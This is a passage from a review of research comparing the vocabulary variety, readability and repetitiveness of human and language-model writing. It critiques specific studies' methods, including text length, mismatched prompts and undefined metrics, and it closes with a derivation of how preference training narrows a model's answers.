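The seven models left out of the table fall between these extremes, with a few slight exceptions. Llama 3 8B and Mixtral-8x7B had more monosyllables (67.7% and 67.4%), Llama 3 8B had fewer polysyllables (12.5%), and Mixtral-8x7B had a lower lexical diversity score (1.3). All twelve models differ from the students in the same direction in every column. At face value, more than half of the words in a student's essay repeated an earlier word, compared with about one in seven in a text by GPT-4.

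### Similarity between texts

Smith and colleagues also compared texts written for the same prompt, using cosine similarity and a word-level edit distance, which is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. By this measure, the students' essays resembled each other less than the models' texts did, and their similarity varied more from pair to pair. Among the models, WizardLM-2-8x22B produced the most similar texts, followed by Llama 3 70B and WizardLM-2-7B, and GPT-4 produced the least similar.

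Among the models, GPT-4 used the most distinct words per text and produced the texts least similar to one another. The students used the fewest distinct words per text, but their texts were the least similar overall. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) also found that essays by one model on one prompt generally shared more exact wording than human essays did, although Llama's essays were about as varied in meaning as people's.

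One model wrote all fifty texts in its set, whereas about 1,700 students wrote the essays on each PERSUADE prompt. The students differed in age, ability and how much they wrote. An essay of 200 words and one of 600 are at least 400 edits apart regardless of content, and the researchers don't report whether they adjusted the distance for length. Many writers together would look more varied than one model even if each of them wrote much the same essay every time they were asked. Comparing one model with many students may be right for a teacher whose whole class has started to use one chatbot, but it can't show that a model varies less than a person does.

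### Different prompts

The table's human row covers the 15 PERSUADE prompts, while the model rows cover all 5,015, so the table does not compare people and models on the same prompts. Only 750 of each model's 250,750 texts (0.3%) were written for prompts that the students also answered, and the paper gives no separate scores for those texts.

Alpaca's instructions are mostly short requests to explain, list or rewrite something. A model asked to correct a sentence may reply with a dozen words and repeat none of them. The mismatch between these prompts and the student essays could also distort the similarity scores, if they too average over all the prompts. Fifty answers to a factual question with one right answer will be nearly identical, and no student in PERSUADE had to answer such a question.

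The mismatch also affects a test that seems to show how distinctive human vocabulary is. Smith and colleagues trained several classifiers to identify which of 13 sources, the 12 models or the students, had written a text. A classifier that used only word counts was right 54% of the time overall, but it recognised student texts almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The students may well use characteristic words, but a classifier could also do very well by recognising topics, because the student essays are about a handful of subjects, such as phones in school and community service, that hardly occur in the rest of the dataset.

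### Length

The ratio of distinct words to total words falls as a text gets longer, so short answers alone could produce much of the gap. The imaginary writer from the earlier example, whose vocabulary grows as 3 × N^0.7, has a type-token ratio of 0.88 at 60 words, 0.61 at 202 words and 0.50 at 402 words. So one person with fixed habits could cover the whole range from Llama 3 70B to GPT-4, and come fairly close to the students, by writing longer texts.

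Those last two lengths come from the sources. In *The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and understanding argumentative and discourse elements*, Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2022) report that PERSUADE essays average 402 words. Smith and colleagues give an average of 202 words and 13 sentences "for the given prompts". That is far too long for Alpaca's instructions, so it probably describes the texts. Token caps also limited length. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, GPT-4 had to stop at about 190 words and the nine models capped at 512 tokens at about 380, still shorter than the average essay. But caps can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had no listed cap and scored almost as high as GPT-4.

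The paper's estimated reading times contradict all this. Smith and colleagues calculated them from each text's word count and a standard reading speed, and found the shortest times for the students and the longest for GPT-4. Yet an average PERSUADE essay should take about twice as long to read as the longest text GPT-4 could produce under its cap. Perhaps the researchers shortened the essays or did not apply the cap to every text, or perhaps the reading times refer to something other than whole texts. If the student texts really were the shortest, length would have favoured the students, and their vocabulary would be even narrower than it looks. The corpus's documentation and the listed caps seem more trustworthy than the reading times, and 43% is a plausible ratio for a 400-word essay, but only the actual word counts for each source could settle the question.

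In peer reviews of research papers, the ranking of people and models is reversed, and so is the difference in length. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared human reviewers with 12 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Human reviews averaged 155 words and had a type-token ratio of 0.73. The models' reviews averaged 194–516 words, with ratios of 0.57–0.70. In both studies, the group that appears more diverse probably wrote less. But length doesn't explain the differences among the models in the peer-review study, since Llama-3.3-70B wrote the shortest model reviews and had the lowest ratio.

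### The entropy ratio

The entropy gap is the most striking in the table and the hardest to interpret, because Smith and colleagues give no formula for their entropy ratio. The ratio can't be plain word-frequency entropy, since the students' score of 1.9 is too low and GPT-4's score of 18.1 is too high. A 400-word essay in which 43% of the words are distinct has 172 types, and its entropy is at least 4.2 bits even if a single type accounts for all the repetition. To reach 18.1 bits, a text would need about 280,000 equally frequent types.

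One formula that would fit, though this is only a guess, is entropy divided by the number of running words, as a percentage. An essay of 364 words, the PERSUADE median, with 43% distinct words and an evenness of 0.93 has an entropy of about 6.8 bits and would score 1.9%. A 25-word answer that uses three of its words twice has an entropy of 4.4 bits and would score about 18%, close to GPT-4's score. If the guess is right, the ratio depends mostly on length, because entropy grows more slowly than the number of words. The students' low score would then mostly reflect their longer texts.

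The paper gives no formula for the lexical diversity score either. The score ranks the twelve models in nearly the same order as the entropy ratio, so it may not be independent evidence. The figures for GPT-3.5 also conflict. The paper's main text gives an entropy ratio of 14 and a lexical diversity of 3.5, while its table gives 17.8 and 5.9 for the same number of texts. Until someone recalculates both scores with a known formula, it is safer to leave them out of any argument about people and models.

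### Sampling settings

Smith and colleagues list the settings for each model but did not test any model at different settings. The repetition penalty was 1.0 for every model and the frequency penalty was 0.0 wherever they list one. Both values mean no penalty, so penalties did not push the models towards new words. The temperature was 1.0 for Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma-7B and 0.7 for the other ten, so any effect of temperature can't be separated from differences between the models. But temperature does not explain the widest gap in distinct words, which is between GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, because both ran at 0.7.

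The top-p of 0.0 listed for WizardLM-2-7B is probably a misprint. That setting would normally make the software choose the most likely token every time and return practically the same text 50 times. But the larger WizardLM-2 model, with a top-p of 0.9, produced texts that were more similar to one another, and the two models have almost identical scores on every measure of vocabulary.

### The students behind the human row

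The "human" scores in the table come from teenagers' essays. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* introduces the version of PERSUADE that Smith and colleagues used, which contains over 25,000 essays by students in grades 6–12, aged about 11 to 18. In *Distinguishing Effective Writing Styles in the PERSUADE Corpus*, Morris, Crossley and colleagues (2025) break the essays down by grade. Grade 8, when students are 13 or 14, supplied 37% and grade 10 another 33%. Only 4% came from the final year of school. Students still learning English wrote about 9% of the essays.

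Crossley and colleagues kept only essays of at least 150 words in which at least 75% of the words were correctly spelled American English. The human row therefore contains no very short texts, unlike the model rows. The spelling rule is lenient enough to leave in many errors, which inflate the count of distinct words, so the students' true share of distinct words is probably somewhat below 43%.

Choosing better writers would not necessarily close the gap, because the best students wrote far more, which lowers the type-token ratio. Morris and colleagues examined the 4,170 essays that scored above 4 out of 6, which averaged 673 words. The best students may have had larger vocabularies, but replacing the average students with them could easily lower the human score and misleadingly widen the models' advantage.

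The student essays also differ in task. Half are independent, meaning that the student argued from general knowledge, and half respond to a source text. Students tend to reuse words from a text they are discussing. Smith and colleagues do not explain whether the models received the source texts too.

### Syllables and readability

Text length affects the syllable figures less, because the share of long words does not automatically fall as a text grows. One-syllable words made up 78.9% of the students' words and 60.6–67.7% of the models'. If "polysyllabic" means three or more syllables, as it usually does, the students averaged at least 1.26 syllables per word and GPT-4 at least 1.47. For sentences of equal length, this difference amounts to about 17 points on the Flesch Reading Ease scale. Smith and colleagues found that the students' texts were the easiest to read on that scale and that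 Gemma-7B's, which had the most polysyllables, were the hardest.

The students' age is one plausible cause. Subject matter is another, since an essay about phones in school needs fewer technical terms than an explanation of a scientific concept. Comparing models with adults who write in the same genre largely avoids both problems.

Most such comparisons still find that models use longer words or write harder text, though the size of the difference varies widely. In the peer reviews, words averaged 5.80 characters for people and up to 6.61 for the models. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs, was 13.1 for the human reviews, 13.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.4 for Llama-3.3-70B, whose sentences were unusually long. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers. Model summaries scored as harder than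 human ones on seven readability formulas, and harder than the papers' own abstracts. The researchers who wrote the human summaries may have deliberately simplified them for readers outside their field.

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, controlled for content as well as genre. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, to rewrite news articles in its own words without adding or omitting facts, which gave them 496 pairs of texts. The rewrites were nearly as long as the originals, at 496 words against 511. The average word grew from 4.95 to 5.25 characters, and the words were less common in English. The rewrites also scored higher on MTLD. The tendency to use longer words is therefore not confined to comparisons with children or to the models of 2024, though an instruction to use different wording may lead a model to replace common words with rarer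 synonyms.

Cekini and colleagues trained a program on eye-tracking data to predict how long people look at each word. It predicted 233.4 milliseconds per word for the rewrites, which used longer words, and 229.9 for the originals. The predicted total reading time was slightly lower for the rewrites, 115.6 seconds against 117.1, because they had fewer words. The difference per word is much smaller than the program's typical error on a single text, about 15 milliseconds, so it is meaningful only as an average over many articles.

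### Models that continue articles in a fixed genre

Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, kept the genre constant on a much larger scale. They gave instruction-tuned models the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, or the first 180 words of a news article, and asked them to write the rest. For replies on the online forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the models saw only the discussion title. Each model produced hundreds of thousands of texts or more per genre, at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers measured readability and sentence structure, but not lexical diversity.

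| | Mean grade level | Standard deviation of grade level | Median Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, people | 12.6 | 8.2 | 50.4 |
| News, Llama 2 70B | 12.7 | 2.1 | 43.2 |
| News, Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 39.4 |
| Wikipedia, people | 10.8 | 2.7 | 51.1 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 70B | 12.4 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

The models' articles were harder to read by 7–11 points of Reading Ease, a clear difference but smaller than the 17-point gap between GPT-4 and the students that the syllable counts imply. On the forum, the models wrote more simply than people did, so they do not always produce more difficult text. Ju and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the character of a genre, making formal writing more formal and simple writing simpler. Another possible explanation for the forum result is the prompt's instruction to write an "Explain Like I'm Five style reply", which the models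 may have followed more literally than the forum's members do.

The spread of the scores reflects how much the texts differ from one another in style, not in vocabulary. Besides grade level, Ju and colleagues used four measures of sentence structure, such as how many different grammatical relations a sentence contains and how deeply its phrases are nested. Llama's texts were more uniform than the human ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and genre, all except nesting depth on the forum. The models also produced fewer texts or sentences at the extreme end of most scales.

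Length may explain part of the narrowing in grade level. Llama 2's Wikipedia articles had about twice as many sentences as the originals (35 against 18), and an average over more sentences varies less from article to article. The very large spread for human news articles is probably also partly due to web pages with missing punctuation, where a program treats a whole list as one sentence. The researchers calculated readability before cleaning the texts. Neither problem explains why the models' individual sentences were also more uniform in their grammar, and the researchers found similar patterns with and without cleaning. The difference between people and models therefore persisted with the same genre and similar topics, which suggests that mismatched prompts were not its only cause.

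### A fair comparison on the PERSUADE prompts

Smith and colleagues could correct the biggest flaw without generating any new text. They already have 750 texts per model for the 15 PERSUADE prompts and would only need to score these separately. The caps would remain a problem, since an essay that stops after 250 tokens may be little more than an introduction. Generating the essays again without caps, and with current models, would be better.

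Clark and colleagues came close to such a rerun in 2026, although they measured rare word pairs and grammar, not type-token ratios or syllables. They asked 14 models, including several of that year's most capable, for ten essays on each of seven independent PERSUADE prompts, and compared these with 2,934 student essays on the same prompts that had scored 5 or 6. They left out the source-based prompts because, they report, the corpus lacks the articles, though Crossley and colleagues state that it includes them. They also removed titles, formatting and notes to the reader before counting. On rare word pairs and unusual uses of verbs, the small Llama and Olmo models without reasoning training were closest to the students, and the newest models were further away. Results for 2024 models may therefore not hold for those of 2026.

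To measure vocabulary in the same way, researchers would need to add several things to this design:

- The length of every text, and scores at a common length, such as HD-D with several sample sizes.
- Corrected spelling. Clark and colleagues left errors in place, which can make a student's word pairs look rarer than they are.
- Separate results for each grade and score, and a group of adults writing on the same prompts.
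- Results for each prompt. With only seven or 15 prompts, one unusual topic could shift the average, and thousands of essays on the same few topics do not solve that problem.

Measuring similarity needs a different design. Researchers could repeatedly draw 50 student essays on one prompt, from the same grade and of similar length, and compare them with 50 essays from one model. They could also compare them with a set of essays from many models, which would represent a population of writers. If the mixed set were as varied as the students' essays, a single model's low diversity would be due to its being one source. If the mixed set were less varied than the students' essays, the models would have to share habits that the students do not.

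## Word variety within single texts: essays, email and other genres

In most recent comparisons within the same task or genre, a single text by a language model has a more varied vocabulary than a single human text. Earlier studies often found the opposite, partly because older models used less varied words. But some of those studies pooled texts, used ratios that don't correct for text length, or measured phrases instead of single words, so their results don't contradict the newer findings.

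### One essay question, 240 people and four ChatGPT models

Kendro and colleagues avoided the main flaw in Smith and colleagues' comparison by giving people and models the same question. It was a TOEFL essay prompt about whether it is better to have broad knowledge of many subjects or to specialise in one, with a minimum length of 250 words. The 240 human writers came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They were in eight groups of 30, defined by first language (English or another) and highest completed education (high school, bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Four ChatGPT models each wrote 30 essays at the default temperature, with an added instruction to answer in prose.

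| | Running words | Types | MATTR (distinct words per 50) | Evenness | Disparity | Dispersion (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 38.5 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 16.4 |
| All four models | 466 | 249 | 43.0 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 6.9 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 41.3 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 8.7 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 41.5 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 8.2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 44.2 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 5.8 |
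| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 501 | 313 | 45.0 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 4.8 |

The models scored as more diverse on all six dimensions, and every difference was statistically significant. The gap in disparity was small and may not favour the models, since that measure rises with the number of synonyms. The gap in MATTR was large. The average essay by ChatGPT-4.5 or o4 mini had more distinct words per 50 than any of the 240 human essays, the highest of which scored 43.5.

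The models' essays were also 71% longer, which raises volume and abundance directly. People mostly stopped soon after the 250-word minimum. Length doesn't explain the whole gap in abundance. If ChatGPT-4.5's vocabulary grew at the same rate as the imaginary writer's in the earlier example, it would have used about 174 types in 273 words, still well above the human average of 131. MATTR and dispersion depend only on words that are close together, so the extra length should have little effect on them. Evenness tends to fall as a text gets longer, so the extra length probably lowered the models' evenness scores.

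Using a cruder measure, the type-token ratio, a researcher could have reached a different result from these same essays and concluded that ChatGPT-3.5, the oldest model, had a narrower vocabulary than people. Dividing the average number of types by the average number of running words gives 0.46 for ChatGPT-3.5, 0.48 for people, 0.49 for ChatGPT-4, 0.59 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 0.63 for o4 mini.

The human writers' education and first language made no detectable difference to their lexical diversity. Average MATTR ranged from 38.3 to 38.7 across the eight groups. Kendro and colleagues trained a classifier on the four measures other than volume and abundance. It correctly sorted 70 of 72 held-out essays into human and model, but predicted people's level of education no better than chance.

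That result is surprising because some earlier studies found that vocabulary varies with education and first language. Kendro and colleagues suggest that a question about general knowledge gave skilled writers little chance to show a larger vocabulary. They add that participants received a flat fee and may have hurried. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people write for a small payment than of how they write when the result matters to them.

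The two newest models differed more from human writers on MATTR, evenness and dispersion than ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 did. All four models came from one company and answered the same essay prompt, and the abstract of the journal-accepted version, *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With "Human-Like" Lexical Diversity?* (2026), limits its conclusion to ChatGPT models and that prompt.

### How much the scores vary from essay to essay

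Each model's scores varied much less than those of a group of people on both dispersion and MATTR. The standard deviation of the dispersion scores was 1.98 for the models and 4.14 for people. For MATTR, it was 0.57–0.81 within any one model, compared with 1.57–2.09 within a human group of the same size. When the four models are combined, their MATTR standard deviation rises to 1.75, close to the 1.89 for people, mostly because the models have different averages.

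Some of this consistency may come from essay length. MATTR is an average over windows of text, and an average over more windows tends to be steadier. A 466-word essay has 417 windows, while a 273-word essay has 224. Among the models, ChatGPT-4.5 wrote the shortest essays and had the largest spread in MATTR, which fits this explanation. However, its spread was still only about half that of the human group with the smallest spread.

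Each human group also combines thirty writers, so its spread doesn't show how consistent one person would be. *Lexical diversity in human- and LLM-generated text*, a conference abstract about a similar experiment that included Claude and Bard, reports a preliminary finding that model texts varied less than human ones.

### Eighteen newer models in four genres

For SlopBench, published in September 2026, Roongta and colleagues tested much more recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. They wrote 112 fictional tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay, and collected up to ten answers to each from 18 models. The tasks cover email, essays, social media posts and workplace chat. For each genre, the researchers chose one collection of human writing from before ChatGPT.

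Low lexical diversity was considered as a sign of repetitive AI writing, but the idea was dropped because the models scored too high. In a sample of 120 outputs per model and genre, every model had a higher average MTLD than the human collection in every genre. These 72 comparisons are not independent, because all 18 models in a genre are compared with the same human average.

Email is the fairest of the four comparisons, because the human and model texts are similar in length. The human emails, sent by employees of the energy company Enron, have a median of 90 words, and the typical email task allowed up to 110. Average MTLD was 101.5 for the Enron emails. The models' averages were 6% to 48% higher. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest, at 107.3, and Grok 4.5 had the highest, at 149.8.

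The gaps were widest in the genres with the shortest human texts, such as tweets from 2009, but they are less reliable there because MTLD often has to extrapolate when a text is very short. Roongta and colleagues could score only messages of at least 20 words, and they acknowledge that length may explain part of the difference.

The larger weakness is that the human texts don't answer the same prompts. An Enron employee's three-line email to a colleague has a different purpose from a model's polite refusal of a stranger's request. The result shows that these models' emails have more varied vocabulary than one collection of old office email, but not that they have more varied vocabulary than what a person would write for the same task. In Cekini and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of news articles did match the human originals in content, and they also scored higher on MTLD.

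All three researchers work for Slashy, which sells an AI-assisted email program, so their employer has a stake in how people judge AI-written email. They disclose this and have published the outputs and code, so others can check the scores.

### The age of the model

Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, provide the clearest evidence that whether students or ChatGPT use more varied words depends on the model's generation. They collected 90 student essays, each on a different topic, from an online forum where students post essays for feedback, and asked two March 2023 versions of ChatGPT to write on the same topics. MTLD averaged 95.7 for the students, 75.7 for the GPT-3.5 version and 108.9 for the GPT-4 version. Both comparisons used the same topics, measure and student essays, so changing the model was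 enough to reverse the result.

Kendro and colleagues report that Wen and Laporte found the same reversal in personal narratives. ChatGPT-3.5's narratives were less lexically diverse than people's, and ChatGPT-4's were more diverse.

This helps to explain why the literature as a whole leans toward finding lower diversity in model text. Of the 44 studies that *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* covers, 25 used GPT-3.5, so a tally of their results mostly reflects one model from 2022 and 2023. The survey also counts only two studies that found higher diversity in model text. That count omits Herbold and colleagues' result for GPT-4, although the survey cites their essay study for other findings.

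Age does not fully explain the results, because ChatGPT-3.5 scored below the students in Herbold and colleagues' study but above all eight human groups in the TOEFL experiment. The two studies used different measures and probably different versions of the model. The forum students had also sought advice on their essays, while the Prolific participants had little reason to revise. No one has tested which of these differences matters most.

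In two studies of news writing, language models showed less lexical diversity than people. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that six early open models scored 57.4–94.6 on MTLD, compared with 96.5 for human articles. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found the same pattern in instruction-tuned models from as late as 2024.

### Length and the type-token ratio

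*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) compares human writing with the output of 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in eight genres, including news, poetry, recipes and reviews. Each model received prompts based on the human documents, so the genres match. The researchers measured word variety by type-token ratio, without correcting for text length. The table shows the results for six chat models with ordinary random sampling and no repetition penalty.

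| | Average running words | Average type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People | 301 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 290 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 281 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT | 273 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B Chat | 211 | 0.62 |
| Cohere Chat | 191 | 0.64 |
| MPT-30B Chat | 161 | 0.67 |

People fall in the middle of this narrow range. They might score higher than the models at equal length, since the models wrote less and shorter texts have higher ratios, but the human texts varied too much in length to be sure. The standard error that Zanotto and Aroyehun report implies a standard deviation of roughly 320 words, which is more than the average length of the human texts.

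An average type-token ratio can be misleading when lengths vary that much. The imaginary writer from the earlier example has a ratio of 0.75 in a 100-word text and 0.38 in a 1,000-word text, which average about 0.57. In a text of 550 words, the average of the two lengths, the writer's ratio would be only 0.45. Short human texts could therefore have raised the human average considerably, so these averages can't show who has the wider vocabulary at a given length.

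Zanotto and Aroyehun draw conflicting conclusions about whether human or model texts have more varied vocabulary. In the classifier they trained to separate the two, a higher type-token ratio was a sign of model text, yet in their discussion they describe human texts as more varied. The classifier result is partly due to generation settings, because the data include texts generated with a repetition penalty, which raised the ratio to as much as 0.92 for a chat model.

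In Hindi text, the result also depends on the measure. According to *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), most models used more distinct words than human writers but had lower type-token ratios, so these models must have written more words overall.

Text length can also make a weak model's vocabulary look more varied than it is. *ArguGPT* (2023), a study of argumentative essays, found that GPT-2's essays had a higher type-token ratio but that standardised measures reflected their vocabulary better.

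A few comparisons are more informative because the model scored higher even though its texts were longer, and longer texts tend to have lower type-token ratios. In *A stylometric machine learning framework for authorship attribution*, 30 story adaptations by students of German as a foreign language averaged 482 words and a type-token ratio of 0.58, while 30 by ChatGPT averaged 537 words and a ratio of 0.74, a gap that correcting for length would widen.

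### Pooled answers and shared phrases

Several studies that seem to show a wider human vocabulary did not measure single texts. In *Playing with words*, Reviriego, Conde and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT-3.5 with people on several kinds of questions and found that people used more distinct words and had higher lexical richness. But they merged all the answers in each category into one file before counting, so their scores compare the combined vocabulary of many people with ChatGPT's.

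The measures included root TTR and the Maas index, which don't correct properly for file length. The result is therefore compatible with ChatGPT-3.5's higher scores on single essays in the TOEFL experiment.

*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) reports a similar pattern for an early version of ChatGPT in English and Chinese. The researchers sampled one human and one ChatGPT answer to each question and counted the distinct words in each set. ChatGPT's answers were longer, in some categories nearly twice as long, but the human set contained more distinct words. Longer answers should produce a larger vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the human answers were more diverse as a collection, though it doesn't show whether a typical human answer was more diverse than a typical ChatGPT answer.

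*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) also compares human and model answers, but its "lexical diversity" score should be read with more care because it counts shared phrases. The study used data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on example answers. People had written answers to about 15,000 requests, and 12 models then answered the same requests. The human answers scored 89.2 and the models' answers scored 79.6, or 81.5 if each model counts equally.

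The score is 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU-3), where Self-BLEU-3 measures overlap in single words, pairs and triples. A text with few distinct words could score high if those words appeared in varied combinations, so the result doesn't show that people used a larger vocabulary.

The paper also describes the score inconsistently. In the main text, the score comes from comparing each answer with all the others, but the appendix labels the same scores as diversity "within individual responses". The appendix is probably right, because Llama-3.1-8B's score of 75.8 is close to the 75.1 it scored within answers in a later test on other questions, and far from the 55.1 it scored between answers.

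If the scores concern single answers, differences in length make the human and model scores hard to compare. Human answers averaged 78.5 tokens, with a median of 44, and model answers averaged 243.2. An answer of two or three sentences has little room to repeat a phrase. Length can't explain all the differences in score, since DeepSeek-V3 wrote the longest answers and scored 82.6, well above Llama-3.1-8B. But the human advantage might shrink or disappear if the researchers cut all the answers to the same length.

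Schaffelder and Gatt also found that vocabulary grew faster across the human collection, with a Heaps exponent of 0.62 against 0.53–0.58 for the models. This result describes pooled text, and their fitted curves can't be used for single answers. For a human text of 300 tokens, the formula predicts about 424 distinct words, more than the text contains.

### Genre and the human writers

Many early comparisons used short answers to questions, which may have made early ChatGPT look less varied than it was in other writing. Newer comparisons often use essays. *Beware of Words* (2024) found that ChatGPT's lexical diversity tended to be higher in essays than in question answering. Telling the model to write as a person of a particular sex, age or social class had no clear effect, except when it was told to write as a child.

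People's vocabulary also changes with genre, so a genre effect in the model doesn't by itself favour either side. It does mean that a result for essays may not hold for customer support or medical advice. In one unusual genre, lists of themes drawn from patient interviews, the difference between human and model text was modest. *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models* reports a MATTR of 0.70 for human themes and 0.76–0.81 for a model's themes under three kinds of prompts. HD-D was 34.4 for the human themes and 35.9–37.2 for the model's, and the paper describes the scores as similar.

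Many comparisons that favour models use people writing in a foreign language, such as the students of German. In another example, Nguyen's *Corpus-Based Comparison of ChatGPT and Student Writing on Speaking Prompts* reports a type-token ratio of 0.70 for ChatGPT and 0.63 for Vietnamese learners of English on ten shared prompts. Learners may know fewer words and choose familiar ones to avoid mistakes.

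*ArguGPT* offers some evidence that comparing models with stronger writers changes the result. It compared several models with two collections of essays by English learners and with essays for the GRE, a graduate school admission test. The human GRE essays had the largest vocabulary and scored above GPT-3.5 on three measures, but the learners' essays did not show this advantage. More recent models might well have matched the human GRE essays, given how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in Herbold and colleagues' study.

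The TOEFL experiment seems to contradict this, because people with doctorates scored no higher than people who had only finished high school. But someone can earn a doctorate in chemistry without much practice at writing essays, and a person paid a flat fee has less reason to write well than an applicant to graduate school. Skill and effort may matter more than formal education. Researchers could test this by paying experienced writers according to the quality of their essays and giving them the same prompts and word limits as a current model.

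In Herbold and colleagues' study, teachers' ratings of the essays' vocabulary and links between ideas correlated only weakly with MTLD (0.12). The teachers used a scale from 0 to 6 and didn't know who had written the essays. The average ratings were 3.78 for students, 4.41 for GPT-3.5 and 4.81 for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 scored higher than the students despite its much lower MTLD. The teachers may have rewarded precise or formal words, or clear links between sentences, none of which MTLD measures.

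### Repeated openings

Texts can each have a varied vocabulary and still repeat one another heavily. Roongta and colleagues compared the first five words of each model's answers to the same task. A score of 0 means no two answers opened with the same five words, and 100 means they all did. Scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large. On a typical task, the most common opening appeared in about a third of DeepSeek's ten answers and about nine of Mistral's ten.

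Mistral Large ranked near the middle of the 18 models on MTLD. A five-word opening barely affects an email's MTLD, even if the model uses the same opening in all its emails.

Some repetition is reasonable, since the most common opening in most of the email tasks was a greeting to the person named in the prompt, such as "hi carol thanks for reaching". When the researchers removed greetings and headings, however, every model's score fell by less than nine points, and Mistral Large still scored 90.0. Of the variation that the researchers could attribute to either the model or the task, 61% came from the model and 39% from the task. They have no human score for comparison because they did not ask people to write the same email ten times.

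Herbold and colleagues similarly found that every ChatGPT essay in their study began its final section with "In conclusion" and that the opening sentences were also very alike, while the students followed the usual essay structure more loosely. GPT-4 still had higher lexical diversity than the students. That measure is an average of scores for single texts, so it doesn't capture how alike the texts are.

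## Base models compared with instruction-tuned models

Most of the models that researchers have compared with people are instruction-tuned. The differences in word choice may not all come from tuning, because a base model may already write differently from people. A better test of tuning's effect is to compare a base model with its own tuned version. In such tests, several answers to one prompt almost always become more alike after tuning. It is much less clear that the vocabulary inside a single answer gets narrower. In one benchmark, which pooled stories from thousands of prompts, the tuned versions used more varied words than their base models.

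### Why preference training can narrow a model's answers

In the preference stage of instruction tuning, developers commonly turn people's choices between answers into a reward, a number *r*(*y*) that is higher for an answer *y* that raters would prefer. They then train the model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd strings of words that happen to score well. Developers usually start with a model already trained on example answers, but the mathematics is the same for a base model.

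Write π_base(*y*) for the probability of an answer before training and π(*y*) for its probability afterwards. Training tries to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_base(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define π\*(*y*) as π_base(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*) / π_base(*y*)) + β log *Z*. After substitution, the quantity to maximise is β log *Z* minus β times the average of log(π(*y*) / π\*(*y*)). That average is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The best possible model therefore satisfies

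π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, and that raters reward one of them with 1 and the others with 0.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 bits |
| First answer rewarded, β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.64 bits |
| Third answer rewarded, β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.27 bits |
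| Third answer rewarded, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1.54 bits |

With β at 0.5, the reward multiplies an answer's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the rewarded answer was already the most likely, the entropy falls by more than half. But the distribution doesn't always narrow. In the last row, the penalty is stronger and the reward goes to the least likely answer, which leaves the probabilities more even than before.

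Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters tend to reward text that was already likely under the base model, because people favour text that feels familiar. Adding α log π_base(*y*) to the reward is a simple way to represent this preference. The optimal policy then raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β before the other rewards apply. If α equals β and the three answers are equally good in every other respect, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the entropy falls to 1.23 bits.

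The options in this formula are whole answers, not words. It therefore predicts that across-text diversity may fall, with repeated answers to one prompt becoming more alike, but it doesn't predict how varied the vocabulary within each answer will be. If raters like a rich vocabulary, training could make the wording within each answer more varied while making the answers nearly identical to each other, like the two sentences by the imaginary writer B. The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training only approaches, and it leaves out the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers.

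Measurements of next-token probabilities mostly show the expected narrowing. Yang and colleagues found branching factors two to five times lower in aligned models. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, report a closely related quantity, the perplexity of a model's own text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens at each step. When the models wrote comments for Reddit discussions, perplexity fell from 19.3 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 6.9 in the tuned version, and from 16.5 to 2.8 in Qwen2.5-14B. Tuning also made comments written by real Reddit users harder for the models to predict, with perplexity rising from 13.2 to 23.2 for Llama and from 12.9 to 32.2 for Qwen.

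### Three studies of New York Times openings

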